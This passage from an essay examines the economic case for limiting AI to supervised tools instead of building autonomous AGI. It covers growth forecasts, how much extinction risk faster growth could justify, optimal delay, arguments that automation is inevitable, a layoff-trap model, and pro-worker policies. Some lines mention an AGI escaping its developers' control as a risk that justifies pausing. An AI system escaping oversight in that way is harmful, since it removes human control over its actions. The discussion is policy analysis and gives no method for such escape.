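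The results are also sensitive to φ. Sytsma lets it change by up to 0.03 in either direction as agents take over research. A change of 0.01 can move the growth gap by 1 to 3 percentage points, Sytsma estimates, and no economist can measure how AI will affect research that precisely.

### The last few tasks

Other economists expect much less from automation because of bottlenecks. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls these bottlenecks "weak links" and estimates how much they matter.

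Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy's costs, and nothing else changes. GDP is then multiplied by:

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.3. The table applies their formula to several shares and elasticities.

| Share of costs that machines take over | GDP multiple if σ = 0.3 | If σ = 0.5 | If σ = 0.75 |
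|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, such as all software | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One-third, such as all cognitive work | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Two-thirds | 1.6 | 3 | 27 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |
| 100% | No limit | No limit | No limit |

With σ at 0.3, unlimited free cognitive work raises GDP by just under a fifth. Automating 95% of the economy multiplies it by 3.6, about as much as the average gap in the RAND simulations. Only the last row resembles RAND's Agent World, in which agents can replace any worker. So how much growth an economy gives up by forgoing AGI depends heavily on whether AGI could do most human work or all of it, including wiring old buildings and looking after a confused patient at night.

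History supports a low value for σ. The share of American business income that went to owners of computers and related equipment fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, even though computers became far more powerful. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones, one of the two economists, as saying that the computing power on a desk today is roughly 100 million times that of the best machines of the early 1970s. Economic growth nevertheless stayed at around 2%.

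An agent that can learn new work, however, may get past a weak link that stopped earlier machines such as computers, which couldn't choose their own tasks. Jones and Tonetti allow for this by letting automation spread over time in both research and production, and they simulate two futures. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth rises only to 2.5% by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than with constant growth. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

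Jones and Tonetti run the slower version once with full automation eventually possible and once with about 3% of tasks that machines can never do. The two paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. If AI follows the historical pattern, a society could permanently reserve the last few tasks for people without noticeably reducing income over that period. In the faster version, whether growth explodes within about 35 years depends on automating those last few tasks.

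Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost. The figure is shaky, partly because they had ChatGPT judge which tasks firms had automated in each year. Aguirre would also let tools go on automating tasks, so the estimate doesn't measure how much growth his proposal would give up. But it suggests that requiring "meaningful human control" could give up a lot of growth if it meant keeping a person in every task.

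Research has its own weak links. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, argue that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". But they accept that growth could explode if AI fully automated both research and production.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) thinks disagreement about weak links largely explains why economists expect much less growth than people who build AI do. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, based on automation coming much sooner than Jones expects. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) also cites a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. Weak links are therefore a good reason to expect a smaller gap than RAND's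 over the next decade or two, but a much weaker reason if AI quickly learns both physical and office work.

### How valuable would caution have to be?

Sytsma's model omits some benefits of Tool World, such as safety, stability or a fairer distribution of income. He also estimates how large these benefits would have to be to justify giving up the extra growth until 2045, which depends on how much a society dislikes risk.

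| Risk aversion | Extra value Tool World would need, in years of 2025 GDP | As a share of Tool World's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (low) | 2.8 | 23% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 21% |
| 2 | 2.2 | 18% |
| 5 | 1.7 | 14% |
| 10 (high) | 1.2 | 10% |

A more cautious society needs less persuading to forgo AGI, because much of Agent World's advantage comes from a few simulations with very large gains, and a cautious society gives less weight to such unlikely gains.

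These amounts may seem small when agents are supposed to make the economy 3.55 times as large, because the gap opens late and Sytsma discounts future income by 8% a year. At that rate, a dollar in 2045 counts as only 21 cents. Everything Tool World produces over the 20 years is then worth about 12 years of 2025 GDP, and 23% of that is 2.8 years.

Sytsma calls the threshold modest, given that his model leaves out everything that could go wrong with agents and that preventing human extinction might be worth an unlimited amount. His figures imply that even with low risk aversion, about a 10% chance of agents immediately destroying the whole economy would cancel their advantage. That calculation includes no value for people's lives beyond what they would produce by 2045.

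The threshold is high for somebody who isn't worried about catastrophe. If workers receive 60% of national income, it equals between two and nearly five years of everyone's wages. If Agent World keeps its growth advantage after 2045, the threshold rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 years of GDP. So Sytsma's result is much more useful to people who want to forgo AGI for safety than to those who rely on the economic case alone.

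### Growth against catastrophe

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk faster growth would justify. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year, with a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of death is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so society should use the AI. If the risk is 2%, the equivalent loss is 12% and society should stop at once.

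If the growth advantage were 2.6 percentage points, RAND's median, instead of 10, the highest acceptable risk under the same rule would be 0.43% a year, or about 1 in 230.

As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them compared with staying alive. How quickly depends on γ, the measure of risk aversion that Sytsma also uses. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, and society would run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. If γ is 2, satisfaction has an upper limit, so society would stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, after taking a 4% risk of extinction.

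Jones then considers a single gamble. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting if the alternative is 2% growth and an unchanged death rate.

| What AI delivers if it goes well | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption immediately | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

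If γ is 2 or 3, infinite wealth justifies barely more risk than ordinary fast growth does, because there is a limit to how much money can improve people's lives. Halving the death rate would justify far more. The strongest reason to accept the risk of AGI is therefore medical, and a study that measures only GDP, like RAND's, can't capture it.

But the lives AGI would save are a reason to build it only if tools wouldn't save them too. If tools could also eventually halve the death rate, the acceptable risk would fall back towards the first row. Developing a single drug seemed likely to take a year or two longer with tools than with autonomous agents, at least while trials and laboratories stay roughly as they are. On that evidence, the acceptable risk is nearer 5% than 29% if γ is 2. Someone who expects AGI to transform medicine within a decade would put the acceptable risk much higher.

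In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones points out that weak links delay the large gains from AI but may bring some of the dangers forward. An AI that writes software better than any person might raise GDP by only 1%, yet help a criminal break into the financial system or a virology laboratory. The criminal could use either a tool or an agent, so stopping short of AGI wouldn't remove the danger.

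### Delay and refusal

Jones leaves out the possibility of waiting until AI is safer, which is central to Aguirre's proposal. In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre argues that rushing is riskier than waiting, because almost everyone would still get the benefits of AGI if people waited until it was safe, whereas a disaster caused by rushing could be permanent.

Delaying AGI costs the economy far less than refusing it permanently. The table uses RAND's median growth rates of 2% and 4.6%, with the simplifying assumption that they continue after 2045.

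| Policy | GDP in 2045 (2025 = 100) | GDP in 2075 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents from the start | 246 | 948 |
| Tools for ten years, then agents | 191 | 737 |
| Tools only | 149 | 269 |

After a ten-year delay, the economy stays 22% smaller than it would have been, which puts it less than six years behind. An economy that never adopts agents is 40% smaller by 2045 and 72% smaller by 2075. The delayed economy might catch up, because companies would have ten more years to build data centres and improve their software before agents arrived.

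Sytsma's estimate of the cost of delay is higher. He calculates that letting agents start multiplying one year sooner would be worth about 60% of a year's GDP in the median simulation, or roughly 5% for each month. The middle 90% of simulations range from 20% to 380%. A two-year delay would therefore cost about 1.2 years of GDP, which is also the lowest safety benefit that would justify Tool World.

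The 60% estimate is probably too high. Sytsma assumes that the whole economy moves one year ahead, including growth that would have happened without agents. By the same method, an economy growing at 2% a year would gain about 20% of GDP from moving one year ahead. The cost per year of delay also can't stay constant as the delay gets longer. At 60% a year, a five-year delay would cost three years of GDP, more than Sytsma's highest estimate for going without agents until 2045.

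If Jones and Tonetti's slower version is right, waiting gives up much less income. Average income in 2060 would be only 13% above trend even with unrestricted automation, and an economy limited to tools would still get part of that gain.

### People who can't wait

Income lost to a delay can be recovered later, but people who die in the meantime can't come back. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher best known for warning about superintelligence, considers only the interests of people alive now. He notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and compares AI with risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

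His simplest model assumes that superintelligence would cure ageing and raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. Building it immediately would then increase life expectancy if the chance of it killing everyone were below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is slightly more than 40. This result depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year assumption. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the chance would have to be below 33%.

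The 97% applies to a choice between building AGI now and never building it. If people can wait for safety research, Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually between zero and nine years. Suppose the risk is 20% and another year of research would reduce it to 15%. About 2.5% of people die each year in his model, so waiting that year would raise the share who benefit from 80% to about 83%. If the research reduced the risk only to 19%, waiting would lower the share to 79%.

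That death rate is too high for a short delay. Bostrom spreads deaths evenly over the 40 years an average person has left, but 62 million people die each year, less than 0.8% of the world's population, because most people alive are young or middle-aged. At the actual rate, waiting a year is worthwhile even if it reduces the risk only from 20% to 19%. Correcting the assumption would generally favour longer delays, though not indefinite ones.

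Bostrom's model also leaves out everyone who hasn't been born yet. Extinction would prevent their lives, whereas a delay would do them little harm. In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom says that, all things considered, he wouldn't endorse considering only existing people.

Waiting would also hurt some people more than others. Bostrom's reasoning implies that people who are old, sick or poor should want AGI sooner than those who are young and comfortable. Not all older people agree. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom, at 58, calls the case for speed "abhorrent" under present circumstances and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

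The length of the delay determines whether Aguirre's "almost everyone" is accurate. At the current rate, about 120 million people, or 1.5% of the world's population, would die during a two-year delay. Nearly 1.9 billion would die during a 30-year delay. AGI wouldn't have prevented all of these deaths, especially at first, but with a 30-year delay many people now over 50 would miss any benefits it brought.

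Delay is also worth more if researchers use it well. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once developers have a system capable of AGI that they can study before releasing it, so he favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing, typically for a few months or years. Aguirre would stop before anyone builds such a system. That avoids the risk that it escapes or someone steals it, but limits researchers to what they can learn from weaker models.

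A delay also needs a way to end. Aguirre wants to wait until developers can guarantee that AGI is safe, yet he argues that general AI of the current kind is unpredictable even in principle. Unless somebody invents a different kind, his delay would become a permanent refusal, with the costs in the last row of the table. Bostrom instead models a rule under which developers release the system soon if it keeps passing tests and continue working on it if it fails. The tests would have to be reliable, and companies would have to accept a failed result even when waiting was expensive.

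## Would competition force full automation anyway?

Competition gives each company and country a reason to automate as much as it profitably can, but a rule binding all competitors would remove much of that pressure. Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, doubt that any such rule could last. They call the choice between AI tools and autonomous agents false because, they say, somebody will build the agents anyway. In their view, people can only decide whether to speed this up or wait for others to do it.

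### The argument for inevitability

Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water still reaches the bottom. Their argument has four steps.

1. Each invention depends on earlier ones, and once the ingredients exist, somebody soon combines them. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium. More recently, enough computing to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.
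2. Societies without any contact arrive at similar technologies. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and standing armies.
3. Attempts to prevent a technology fail if it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages".
4. AI that replaces workers offers such advantages, since it can do more work without needing more people, as with the cleaning robots. A country that goes without it will quickly fall far behind.

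Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* (2025) replies to each part of Mechanize's essay. The title compares the essay's argument to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides whom to save before they are born. Both sides have a commercial stake. Mechanize's essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs, and Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI that learns from one person and works on that person's behalf.

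Drago says nobody should need to recruit for something inevitable. This isn't quite fair, because Barnett and colleagues say that effort can make automation arrive sooner, and they expect automation to lead to medical cures.

### Would somebody else have invented it?

More than one person or team has often pursued the same important invention. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Potter 2025) examined about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970. In 105 cases, more than one person or team had described or attempted a plausible version, and in 72 of those, more than one had succeeded or come close. The legal scholar Mark Lemley writes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that independent teams invent almost all significant technologies at nearly the same time. Potter's count suggests that Lemley's claim is too strong if it refers to working devices.

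Ordinary discoveries are much less certain. The economist Matt Clancy estimates in *How common is independent discovery?* that only 2–3% of scientific papers report a discovery that another team makes at about the same time. If somebody else has a 3% chance each year of finding an abandoned idea, the idea has a 54% chance of staying lost for 20 years. At 10% a year, which Clancy considers plausible for ideas that obviously matter, that chance falls to 12%.

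AGI is an unusually obvious goal, so if one company gave it up, another would very probably build it. A single responsible company is therefore unlikely to prevent AGI by abstaining. But past races between inventors are weak evidence about what would happen under a ban. When lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876, both men were free to build one and could expect a patent to make them rich. Inventors may behave differently when the law forbids an invention instead of rewarding it.

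The argument from isolated societies is weaker. Drago points out that Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but didn't build carts. Some historians blame a lack of suitable animals, though a wheelbarrow doesn't need one. The ancient Greeks built a mechanical calculator for tracking the heavens, and nobody made anything as complex for roughly 1,500 years. American and Soviet mathematics diverged during the Cold War. Clancy recounts that a Harvard mathematician was stuck for 20 years on a problem that nobody in America could help with, then learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems.

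So societies can leave useful technologies undiscovered or unused for a very long time. But two years after Cortés arrived, Spaniards with steel and guns captured the Aztec capital, helped by many local allies and smallpox. A society can manage without a technology for centuries if its neighbours also go without it, but it may not have much time to catch up once they adopt it.

Drago also objects that the thesis is unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say that any technology people haven't adopted either wasn't decisive enough or will be adopted eventually. This is a fair criticism of the general claim about technology. The narrower claim in the third step is easier to check, because governments have tried to restrain several technologies.

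### When restraint has worked

Barnett and colleagues sensibly argue that a technology is easy to restrain if people have a substitute that works about as well and costs little more.

| Technology | Was there a close substitute? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Yes: coal, gas and dams produce the same electricity | The United States nearly stopped building reactors, while other countries continued |
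| Human cloning | Mostly: IVF helps many people who can't otherwise have children | Nobody is known to have cloned a person |
| Nuclear weapons | Only for countries with a nuclear-armed ally | A few countries built them, and many others that could have didn't |
| Strong encryption | No: secure payments and private messages need it | American controls collapsed within five years |

Nuclear power is a poor guide to AGI unless tools can replace AGI as easily as gas can replace uranium. The ban on human cloning has lasted, but Barnett and colleagues reasonably point out that it hasn't faced a hard test. A country that cloned its best scientists would have to wait decades for the clones to grow up.

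They count nuclear weapons as a failure of restraint, and nobody prevented their invention. But the weapons have spread much more slowly than many people feared. In 1963, President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and more than sixty years later only nine are known or believed to. Germany and Japan rely on American protection instead. This is limited comfort for people who want to forgo AGI, because a single country that built it could sell its services to the whole world.

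Encryption is the most similar to AI in one respect, since both are software. In the 1990s, the US government classified strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which had a built-in way for officials to listen in. But anyone with an ordinary computer could copy and run encryption programs. The same problem would arise if somebody published a finished AGI that could run on widely available hardware. Training a new frontier model, however, takes a large data centre, which is much easier for inspectors to find than a copied program. Restraint is therefore likely to be more feasible before AGI is built than afterwards.

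The substitute test also links Aguirre's premises. If tools can deliver almost everything people want, they are a close substitute for AGI, and governments should find a ban fairly easy to keep. If AGI is worth much more than tools, a ban gives up more and is harder to keep. Tools look like a close substitute in laboratory science for at least the next few years, but a poor one in cheap, high-volume office work, where paying a person to supervise can cost more than running the AI.

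### Can governments and customers create a substitute?

Drago's best reply is that people can create a substitute where none exists. Solar and wind power once cost far more than coal, and subsidies kept them going until mass production made them competitive. He wants a similar effort for AI that helps people instead of replacing them. His other examples are the Moon landings and AI itself. Google gave away the research behind today's language models, and OpenAI started as a nonprofit with donors who weren't expecting a return. Deliberate choices like these can bring a technology forward by years. Holding a technology back is harder because almost everyone has to agree to it, when even one determined funder can speed up development.

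The comparison with solar power also has a problem with costs. A solar panel replaces coal outright, but an AI tool still needs a user, and mass production doesn't make the user's time cheaper. In the earlier example of a 40-hour project, an agent alone costs $100 and an agent with supervision costs $300. If the price of AI halves, the costs fall to $50 and $250, so the supervised version goes from three times as expensive to five times as expensive. Tools can stay competitive on price only if they also need less supervision, which makes them more like the agents they are supposed to compete with.

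Drago expects scarce talent to help prevent full automation. So few people can advance the best AI systems that Meta reportedly offered one researcher a billion dollars, then another half billion when the first offer failed. If many such people refused to work on replacing workers, progress would slow. But they would have to turn down enormous sums, and their skills may become less scarce as AI agents take on more of the work.

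He also predicts a large market for tools that keep people employable. More individuals would want such tools than there are companies seeking to automate, so toolmakers would get feedback from more customers and could improve their products faster. He concedes that the market has to develop early, because people who have lost their incomes can't buy much.

A bigger difficulty is that workers would buy the tools but employers would decide whom to hire. Once an AI agent can do the books, even a bookkeeper with an excellent tool has to match the agent's price or offer something the agent can't. Drago hopes that an AI trained on one person's private knowledge could provide that advantage. But if that AI mostly worked by itself, its owner would be living more on income from an asset than on wages. That might be a good outcome, but it isn't what people usually mean by keeping workers in their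 jobs.

Drago's assessment of agents is also out of date. In October 2025, he quoted experts who thought agents barely worked. Within a year, agents were rewriting very large programs with one engineer supervising.

### The layoff trap

Companies may automate more than is good even for their own profits. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains this with a model in which workers are also customers.

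In the model, N equal firms sell the same product. A firm that replaces a worker with AI saves s, which is the wage minus the cost of the AI. The worker then has less to spend, so the industry loses ℓ in sales:

ℓ = wage × share of lost pay not recovered × share of income spent on the industry's products

The firms divide the market equally, so the firm that made the layoff loses only ℓ/N, and its rivals lose the rest, an externality (a cost that falls on others). If all workers are equally easy to replace, the firm automates when s exceeds ℓ/N, even though the industry gains only when s exceeds ℓ.

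Suppose ten firms split an industry's sales equally. One of them employs a worker for $100,000 a year, and AI can do the job for $70,000. The worker spends half of any income on the industry's products and, if replaced, finds no new job. Replacing the worker saves the firm $30,000 a year but costs the industry $50,000 in sales. The firm bears only $5,000 of that loss, so it comes out $25,000 ahead. Its nine rivals lose $5,000 each, and the industry as a whole is $20,000 worse off.

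The same calculation applies to every firm. The table shows how one firm's annual profit changes if each firm that automates replaces one worker.

| | Nine rivals keep their workers | Nine rivals replace theirs |
|---|---|---|
| This firm keeps its worker | $0 | −$45,000 |
| This firm replaces its worker | +$25,000 | −$20,000 |

The firm is $25,000 better off if it automates, whatever its rivals do. So all ten firms automate, and each ends up $20,000 worse off than if none had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone's best individual choice leaves everyone worse off. A firm that foresees this outcome still does better by automating, and if the firms promised each other to hold back, each would gain $25,000 by breaking the promise.

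More competition makes the problem worse. A monopolist would keep the worker, because automating the job would save $30,000 but lose the whole $50,000 in sales. With two firms, each automates because its $25,000 share of the loss is less than the $30,000 it saves, and with a hundred firms that share falls to $500.

If some tasks are harder to automate than others, firms stop automating at some point. Suppose the wage is 100, AI costs 30, and displaced workers recover 30% of their pay and spend half their income on the industry's products. Suppose also that the cost of fitting AI into the business rises by 1 for each percentage point of tasks already automated. A monopolist then automates 35% of tasks, which gives the industry its highest profit. With two firms, each automates 52.5%. With ten, each automates 66.5%, and with a very large number, each automates almost 70%.

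Better AI can also widen the gap. If AI produces more than the worker it replaces, each firm hopes to take customers from its rivals by automating. When they all automate, no firm gains market share, but the additional automation remains.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare six policies and conclude that only a tax on automation fully solves the problem. In the ten-firm example, the right tax is $45,000 per replaced worker, the amount that replacing the worker costs the firm's rivals. This tax turns the firm's $25,000 gain into a $20,000 loss. A 40% tax on profits would still leave the firm $15,000 better off for automating. A universal basic income raises sales by the same amount whether or not the firm automates, so it doesn't affect the decision. Retraining and sharing profits with workers reduce the damage but don't generally eliminate it.

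The conclusion is narrower than it sounds, because the six don't include a legal cap on automation. In the model, a cap at the right level would work as well as the tax. Aguirre's proposal is closer to a cap, though it would limit what AI can do rather than how many workers a firm replaces.

### How well does the trap hold up?

The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. If they spent half, all ten firms would still automate, and each would end up $40,000 worse off instead of $20,000, because owners with lower profits would buy less too.

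Money that leaves the industry is a more serious problem for the model. The $70,000 that a firm pays for AI becomes income for chipmakers, power companies and their employees, who spend or save it. If they and the firms' owners save more, interest rates tend to fall, and other people borrow and spend more. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that this would replace the lost demand in a smoothly working economy. They argue that it would not if interest rates are already near zero, or if people who lose their jobs can't borrow while they retrain. The trap is therefore most plausible when layoffs are sudden or happen during a slump.

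The losses are also in money rather than goods. In the basic model, the industry produces as much after the layoffs as before, and the price falls until customers buy it all, so anyone whose income hasn't changed can afford more.

The result depends on how quickly displaced workers find new work and how much it pays. If they recover half their pay in the ten-firm example, the industry loses only $25,000 in sales for each $30,000 saved, so its total profit rises. The industry breaks even if they recover 40%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect workers to recover only part of their pay, because past research found that laid-off workers earned less for years afterwards. If workers instead moved into better-paid jobs, the externality would reverse and firms would automate too little.

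Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that AI hasn't yet displaced people on the scale the model requires. Mass layoffs together with falling profits would be the sign to look for.

Real firms also differ in market share, customers and technology. A company with 40% of the market would bear $20,000 of the lost sales and still automate to save $30,000, but one with more than 60% would lose more than it saved, so it wouldn't automate. A company whose customers live abroad would lose almost no sales by automating. A company with much better AI than its rivals might profit even after all of them had automated, and it would probably oppose the tax.

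Few workers spend close to half their income on what their own industry makes. If a bank lays off clerks, most of the spending they cut would have gone to landlords, supermarkets and car dealers. The bank bears almost none of the loss, which makes the externality larger from its point of view. Because most of the loss falls outside banking, an agreement among banks would also achieve very little.

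For AGI, the most important assumption is the price of AI. Suppose it falls from $70,000 to $20,000 for each worker replaced. The saving is then $80,000, more than the $50,000 in lost sales, so each of the ten firms gains $30,000 when all automate. A monopolist would automate too. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas likewise find that once AI can cheaply do most work, owners no longer lose by automating everything, and the remaining problem is how to share the income.

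The trap therefore explains a rush into expensive, mediocre automation better than it explains a race to adopt cheap AGI. If AGI were cheap enough, employers would want it even without competitors. A government that wanted to forgo it would then have to overrule employers, rather than protect them from the competitive pressure they put on each other.

### Firms under one law

Competition is easiest to control among firms that answer to the same government. If one accounting firm pays people to supervise its AI agents, a rival that doesn't can undercut it and take its customers. If the law requires both firms to supervise their agents, customers pay more, but neither firm loses business to the other by obeying.

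Companies would still be tempted to skip required supervision. If skipping it saves $200 on a job and inspectors catch one violation in 1,000, the penalty has to exceed $200,000 to make cheating unprofitable. Inspectors can check a few large companies much more easily than thousands of small ones.

The law also has to deal with imports, because a foreign company can do a hotel's accounts over the internet, though it can't clean the rooms. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn that a tax on automation in one country could move the automation abroad, and suggest charges at the border like those some governments use for carbon emissions. Such charges would be harder to collect on online services like accounting than on physical goods like steel.

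### A handful of AI developers

AI developers face a different kind of pressure from the firms in the layoff model. In that model, a firm that keeps its workers preserves a little of the industry's demand even if no other firm does the same. A developer that gives up AGI may only delay it, because a single rival that succeeds can run as many copies as its computers allow and serve everyone's customers. An agreement among four of the five leading developers could fail completely if the fifth carried on.

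On the other hand, there are few leading developers, and they need huge numbers of specialised chips. A government can watch five companies more easily than every office that might use an agent. It can also reduce the reward for building AGI by making it illegal to sell. A ban would matter most in the largest markets, since a developer that couldn't sell AGI in the United States, Europe or China would struggle to recover the cost of training it.

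### Countries without a common government

Countries are the hardest case, because nobody can impose a rule on all of them. The pressure on a country to automate fully depends on how fast it would fall behind if it abstained. The table shows how many times larger an automating economy becomes than an abstaining one if both start at the same size and the abstaining one grows by 2% a year.

| Growth rate of the country with AGI | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
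|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| 4.6% | 1.13 | 1.29 | 1.65 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| 30% | 3.4 | 11 | 128 |

The second row uses the median growth rate for agents in the RAND simulations. On those figures, the abstainer falls behind gradually, and a country can live with a gap of 29%. Output per person is at least a quarter higher in the United States than in France, partly because Americans work longer hours, and competition hasn't forced France to give up its holidays. If the adopter grew at 30% a year, though, the abstainer would be a minor economy within a decade. Barnett and colleagues' claim that abstainers will "quickly fall far behind" is therefore true only if AGI produces growth far above RAND's median.

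Trade would narrow the gap somewhat. The abstaining country could import cheap goods and new medicines from countries with AGI, as most countries now import medicines they didn't invent. But if it also imported cheap AI services, its workers would face much the same competition as if it had built AGI itself.

Military pressure could come sooner than economic pressure. Nuclear weapons add nothing to a country's income, but several countries spent heavily to get them. If AGI could disable an enemy's defences, a government might feel forced to build it even if it expected little extra growth.

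A shared ban would remove the fear of falling behind, but a country that cheated while everyone else complied would have the gains from AGI to itself. If inspectors took a year to notice, its economy would have pulled ahead of the others by about 2.5% at RAND's median rate, or 27% if it grew by 30%. An economic advantage of 2.5% is hardly worth risking a trade embargo. A military advantage might be, so inspectors would need to detect preparations before anybody finished building AGI.

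Governments that take the danger of AGI seriously would have less reason to cheat. A government that expects AGI to escape its control doesn't want to be the first to build it, and mainly needs assurance that no one else will, which inspections can help provide. Deterring a government that thinks AGI is safe and wants the lead for itself requires a penalty as well.

### Pressure and inevitability

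Barnett and colleagues argue persuasively that competition pushes each participant towards automation. A single company, and sometimes a single country, can lose a lot by holding back and still not prevent automation. But governments can change the incentives for all the participants at once, so this doesn't show that automation is unstoppable. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, grants that humanity isn't very coordinated now, but objects that the argument leaves out the possibility that it will get better at acting together.

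The essay also concedes that "delaying or regulating" a powerful technology may be possible, and denies only that people can give it up entirely. Aguirre asks first for a delay, so much of the historical argument doesn't apply to his proposal.

It does apply to a permanent ban, which would have to survive every change of government and every fall in the cost of computing. If a ban had a 3% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 74% chance of lasting ten years but only a 5% chance of lasting a century.

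## Is stopping short of AGI a good way to protect workers?

Forbidding AGI would protect people whose jobs are too varied for narrow machines, but do little for people whom narrow machines can already replace. Governments could instead steer AI towards uses that make workers more valuable, or they could let AI replace workers and then distribute what it produces. Either might cost less than a ban. The best argument for a ban is that this sharing may not last once governments and companies no longer need people's work.

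### What a ban would protect

Korinek and Stiglitz (2022), in *Steering Technological Progress*, contrast Google Maps, which created work for drivers, with Waymo's driverless taxis, which threaten it. Both are narrow tools, so a ban on AGI would allow both. Aguirre himself expects many workers to be displaced even without AGI.

A ban on AGI would do more for an office manager, who might order supplies, calm an angry client and rearrange the rota in one morning. Replacing that person with narrow tools would take several systems and somebody to coordinate them. A ban would also protect the jobs that displaced people move into. A taxi driver who loses work to Waymo can become a care assistant, but if AGI with capable robots could do care work, the cost of using it would limit care assistants' pay too.

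### When steering is better than sharing

Korinek and Stiglitz's 2020 draft of the same paper starts from the textbook result that if a government could move money between people at no cost, it should let firms use whatever technology produces the most and then share the output. Real governments lose some of the money to administration and tax avoidance, and taxes discourage some work.

Suppose a cleaning robot would add $30 million a year to its owners' incomes and take $20 million from cleaners. If a fifth of every transfer is lost, fully compensating the cleaners costs the owners $25 million, leaving them $5 million ahead. If half is lost, it costs them $40 million, more than they earn from the robot. The break-even point is a loss of one-third, and above that the government may do better to discourage the robot. Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) find that steering technology is worth more where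 safety nets are less efficient.

They also find that steering at first becomes more useful as technology reduces the value of labour. Past a critical threshold, however, too little labour income is left to protect, and the best policy shifts towards redistribution.

Companies sometimes automate when it wastes resources, which is another reason to steer technology. Suppose a machinist earns $40 an hour because the company depends on what she knows, but her best alternative job pays $30. A machine that does her work for $35 saves the company $5 an hour. But it uses $35 of resources to free a worker whose time is worth $30 elsewhere, so the economy loses $5. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that companies aim automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere.

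### Proposals for pro-worker AI

Acemoglu and colleagues make nine proposals. The most general is to tax labour and automation equally, because the US taxes hiring people much more heavily than buying equipment or software. Suppose taxes add 25% to the cost of a worker and 5% to the cost of software. A worker who costs $40 an hour before tax then costs the firm $50, while software that costs $45 before tax costs it a little over $47. The firm buys the software, although the worker is cheaper before tax. If both were taxed at the same rate, it would keep the worker.

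They would also use public spending on health care and education. American governments paid for 43% of the $4.9 trillion spent on health care in 2023, and they fund 92% of school spending, so they can ask for AI that helps nurses and teachers. There is a precedent in electronic records, which spread from about 10% of hospitals to nearly all of them in less than a decade after a 2009 law introduced payments and penalties. Medicare could similarly pay for care by nurse practitioners who use AI tools. This is probably the most practical of the nine, because a buyer only has to specify what it wants and doesn't have to classify every AI product. However, it can't do much for people in accounting or advertising.

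The most novel proposal, from Acemoglu and colleagues, would give workers more legal control over the use of their expertise to train AI. Companies increasingly train AI on recordings of their staff's best work, and the staff become expendable once the AI can reproduce it. Giving each worker an individual right might not be enough, though. If an insurer employs 1,000 claims assessors and needs records from only 20 of them, each assessor has a reason to sell before somebody else does, and the 980 who don't sell lose their jobs with no payment. The right would be worth more if a union held it for all of them.

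The other proposals include research grants, stricter antitrust enforcement, more say for workers and looser licensing rules. Most of the nine proposals would matter mainly where automating a job costs about the same as assisting the worker. Equal tax rates wouldn't save a job if AGI could do $40 of work for $4, though Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that AGI is near.

### How high should an automation tax be?

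A tax on machines could protect wages as AI gets cheaper. In an example from a 2025 version of Korinek and Stiglitz's paper, robots can do everything workers can, so the wage can't exceed the cost of a robot plus any tax on it.

The table shows a simple case in which the wage is $40 an hour before robots arrive, other capital receives a third of income, and the government cares only about workers and gives them all the revenue.

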